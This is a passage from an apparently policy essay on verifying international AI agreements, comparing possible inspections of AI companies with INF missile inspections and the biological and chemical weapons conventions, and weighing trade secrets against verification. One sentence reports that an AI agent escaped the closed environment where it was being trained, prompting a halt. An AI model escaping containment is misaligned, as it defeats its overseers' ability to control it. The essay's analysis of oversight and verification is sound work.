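No outsider can currently check the declarations that both companies have published, and the same was true of Russia's declarations after March 2020. METR still learned something new from the companies' declarations, so some predictability is possible without inspections. Inspections become necessary once a company or government has a reason to falsify the figures, as it would under a binding limit.

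### Contacts with companies as hosts

The INF inspectors and their escorts were mostly officers who knew the same kind of weapon and served governments that had ordered them to cooperate. At an American data center, the hosts would be a company's engineers and lawyers. Private companies were involved in 1988 too, since the Soviets in Utah monitored a plant owned by Hercules, and most of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor. But Hercules made missiles for a single customer, the U.S. government, which had signed the treaty. An AI company has its own customers, investors and foreign competitors, and the government would probably need a new law to make it admit Chinese officials.

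Existing arrangements rely on the companies' consent. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

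Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how the company allocates its computing power. If other companies did the same, there would soon be people with experience inspecting AI companies and engineers used to working with them.

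Embedded evaluators would not, however, create the contacts between rival governments that gave missile inspections much of their reputation for easing suspicion. Such contacts could be useful for AI. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. If a foreign government had noticed one of its rival's largest sites go quiet and had no one to ask, it might have suspected an accident or a secret change in what the site was doing. Engineers who already knew each other could answer such a question quickly, although a hotline with notifications, like the ones the two nuclear powers used, might do nearly as well with less trouble.

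### The price in secrets

The people best able to inspect an AI company are also best able to learn from it. An engineer who read a rival's training records might improve the next model at home within weeks, whereas measuring an SS-20 missile did not enable an officer to build one.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) describes a general trade-off in monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a country's weapons to assure others that the country is complying, but not so much that its security is threatened. Often no arrangement does both. The paper finds that this trade-off undermined arms control between the great powers before the Second World War, between the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991, where the government feared that inspectors' information would help the United States attack it. These arms races account for almost 40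 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Missile treaties avoided the trade-off by limiting things that an inspector could count, under covers if necessary, without learning how they worked. This is harder with AI because, although counting chips reveals few secrets, the code, the data and the finished model are all valuable, easy to copy, and close to what a verifier needs to examine. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information as a drawback of their own draft, but accept it because they think the race is more dangerous.

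#### The drug industry's precedent

Biological weapons are the most discouraging comparison. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, including visits to commercial plants. The American drug industry opposed routine visits because companies feared that visitors would learn about their microbes and production methods, and that even a false suspicion would damage their reputations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance. Governments have not agreed on inspections since.

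Like drug companies, AI companies are private, depend on trade secrets, and have ordinary equipment that could also be used for forbidden work. If they opposed foreign inspectors as firmly as drug companies did, a treaty could fail in the same way.

The chemical industry is the best counterexample to this precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspectors into commercial plants, and Belfield cites its inspections as rigorous. American chemical makers supported the treaty and had helped to work out rules to protect their secrets. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so an analysis does not reveal what else a plant makes. Baker and colleagues want devices that would do the same for computing. But chemical inspectors have an easier task because they look for listed substances, and there is no agreed list of forbidden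 computations. The devices also do not yet exist in a form that both sides would trust.

AI companies may also have more to gain than drug companies did. The protocol offered the drug industry almost nothing in return, whereas OpenAI argues that shared rules would protect cautious developers from being left behind. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. Baker and colleagues suggest that if verifiers could check how exported chips were used, the US government might lift some of its bans on selling them, increasing chip makers' revenue.

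Some of the secrets may be less safe than the objection assumes. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a state. A rival that could already steal a model would learn less from an inspection. But poor security also makes each visitor more dangerous, which is a reason to strengthen defences before inspections begin, as Belfield's plan would. Under a full halt, knowledge of how to train larger models would also be less useful because nobody could lawfully apply it, though it would regain its value if the treaty collapsed.

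These replies do not address the other half of the American objection to the bioweapons protocol. Washington believed that visits would not only expose secrets but also fail to catch cheats, and an AI treaty based on occasional visits could be rejected for the same reasons. Counting chips avoids both problems because the count reveals little and gives a definite result. Checking what the chips are doing will need instruments that disclose less and detect more than a human inspector. Governments could start testing these instruments at their own data centers before any treaty exists.
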